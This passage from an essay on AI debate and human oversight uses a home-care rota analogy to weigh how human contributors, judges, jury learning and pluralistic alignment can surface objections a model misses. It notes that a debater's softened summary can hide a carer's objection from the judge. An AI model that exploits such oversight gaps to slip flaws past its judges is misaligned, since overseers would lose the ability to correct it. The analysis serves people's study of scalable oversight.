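More importantly for debate, people had already told these agents what counted as a fault by choosing or building the benchmarks that every agent worked towards. The equivalent in home care would be a score that includes the number of different carers each client sees. A model given that score could probably work out a good rota without a carer's advice, but somebody first had to realise that the number mattered. Anthropic, where the study took place, acknowledges that some faults may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The study is therefore good evidence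 that models need little human help to fix a fault they can measure, but it provides almost no evidence about faults that nobody has identified.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. Judges, including former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were by people, preferred the AI reviews, which also contained about a third as many incorrect claims. These results matter to an editor who can have only one review, but King and Worthington did not measure what would happen if AI reviewers replaced human ones everywhere. A hundred AI reviews may all leave out the same point, even if each is better than every human review.

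### How a useful objection can still fail

People can only raise objections they think of. Carers may be good at spotting problems with home visits, but perhaps nobody would know what to worry about in a research plan written by a very capable AI system. Contributors may also share the model's blind spot, like managers who have always measured miles and minutes. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute, includes limited attention and moral blind spots among the reasons human judgements can mislead a model in training. The institute's proposal to let Bob overrule a few human answers could protect a debate from some of these mistakes, but it would not supply objections that people have missed.

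A good objection can also get lost among others. Suppose carers send 60 notes and the judge has time for five. If a copy of the model picks the five most important, it will use its own standards and may rank the note about strangers last. A random choice would include that note only one time in twelve. It would be better to have a person group similar notes first. If thirty carers complained about strangers, their complaint would then take one of the five places, and the judge could see how many people share it.

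The agency also has to make sure the judge reads the carer's own words, not just a debater's summary. If strangers don't seem like a problem, "Some clients may experience an adjustment period" is a fair description of what the carer wrote, but the judge couldn't tell from it that a client had refused to let someone wash her.

### Whom to ask

A group that decides questions well may still be bad at raising them. Suppose ten people look at a schedule, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the problem with strangers. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them notices, but only about a one in 7,000 chance that a majority does. If the agency forwards only the concerns that most people raise, it will almost certainly miss this problem. It should forward any concern that even one person raises and weigh them all later.

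This calculation relies on the ten people noticing different things. Ten managers from one office might do barely better than one. The agency should include carers, relatives and, where possible, the clients themselves, since each group sees something the others don't. In the Swedish interviews, a husband described his wife's distress when a male carer came to wash her, whereas a manager would have seen only that the carer arrived on time.

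The next task is to judge the objections. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. They cite research in which people who could think of alternative versions of an argument's premises were less likely to judge the argument by what they already believed. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether giving more weight to confident answers, or letting people discuss a question before they answer, would help. Weighting by confidence could backfire here, because a manager may be very sure about costs while a carer wonders whether her clients are typical. Discussion might help people judge the objections, but the agency should collect everyone's objections in writing beforehand, so that the first speaker doesn't set the agenda.

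Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of judges explicit. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled its training data would judge a new case. The developer then chooses an imaginary jury, such as six carers, four relatives and two managers, and the system predicts its verdict. In their main example, which concerns abusive comments online, a developer can give more seats to people from groups that often receive such abuse.

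This could help with a value error, since the predicted verdicts of carers and relatives would count even if the debaters weighed only cost. It does much less for a flaw that nobody notices. The imaginary jurors vote on the case as the transcript presents it, so if it doesn't mention strangers, they have nothing to object to. A system that has never seen a carer judge a question about continuity may also predict the carer's verdict badly.

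Clients disagree about continuity, so it may be a mistake to ask for a single verdict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect people's differing values. It could present the whole range of reasonable answers, answer from whichever perspective the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in some population would give it. The first is the most useful for a judge, who would learn that some clients mind strangers and others don't, and could tell the agency to ask each of them. The third could hide a minority's objection, because if one person in twenty would object, the model would mention the objection only about one time in twenty.

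The agency can also choose contributors the way it would choose a second model, by testing them on old schedules that later drew complaints from families. The total number of complaints a person predicts is a poor guide, because the copies may have predicted most of them too. A carer who predicts just three complaints that every copy missed is more useful to the judge than a manager who predicts thirty that the copies also predicted.
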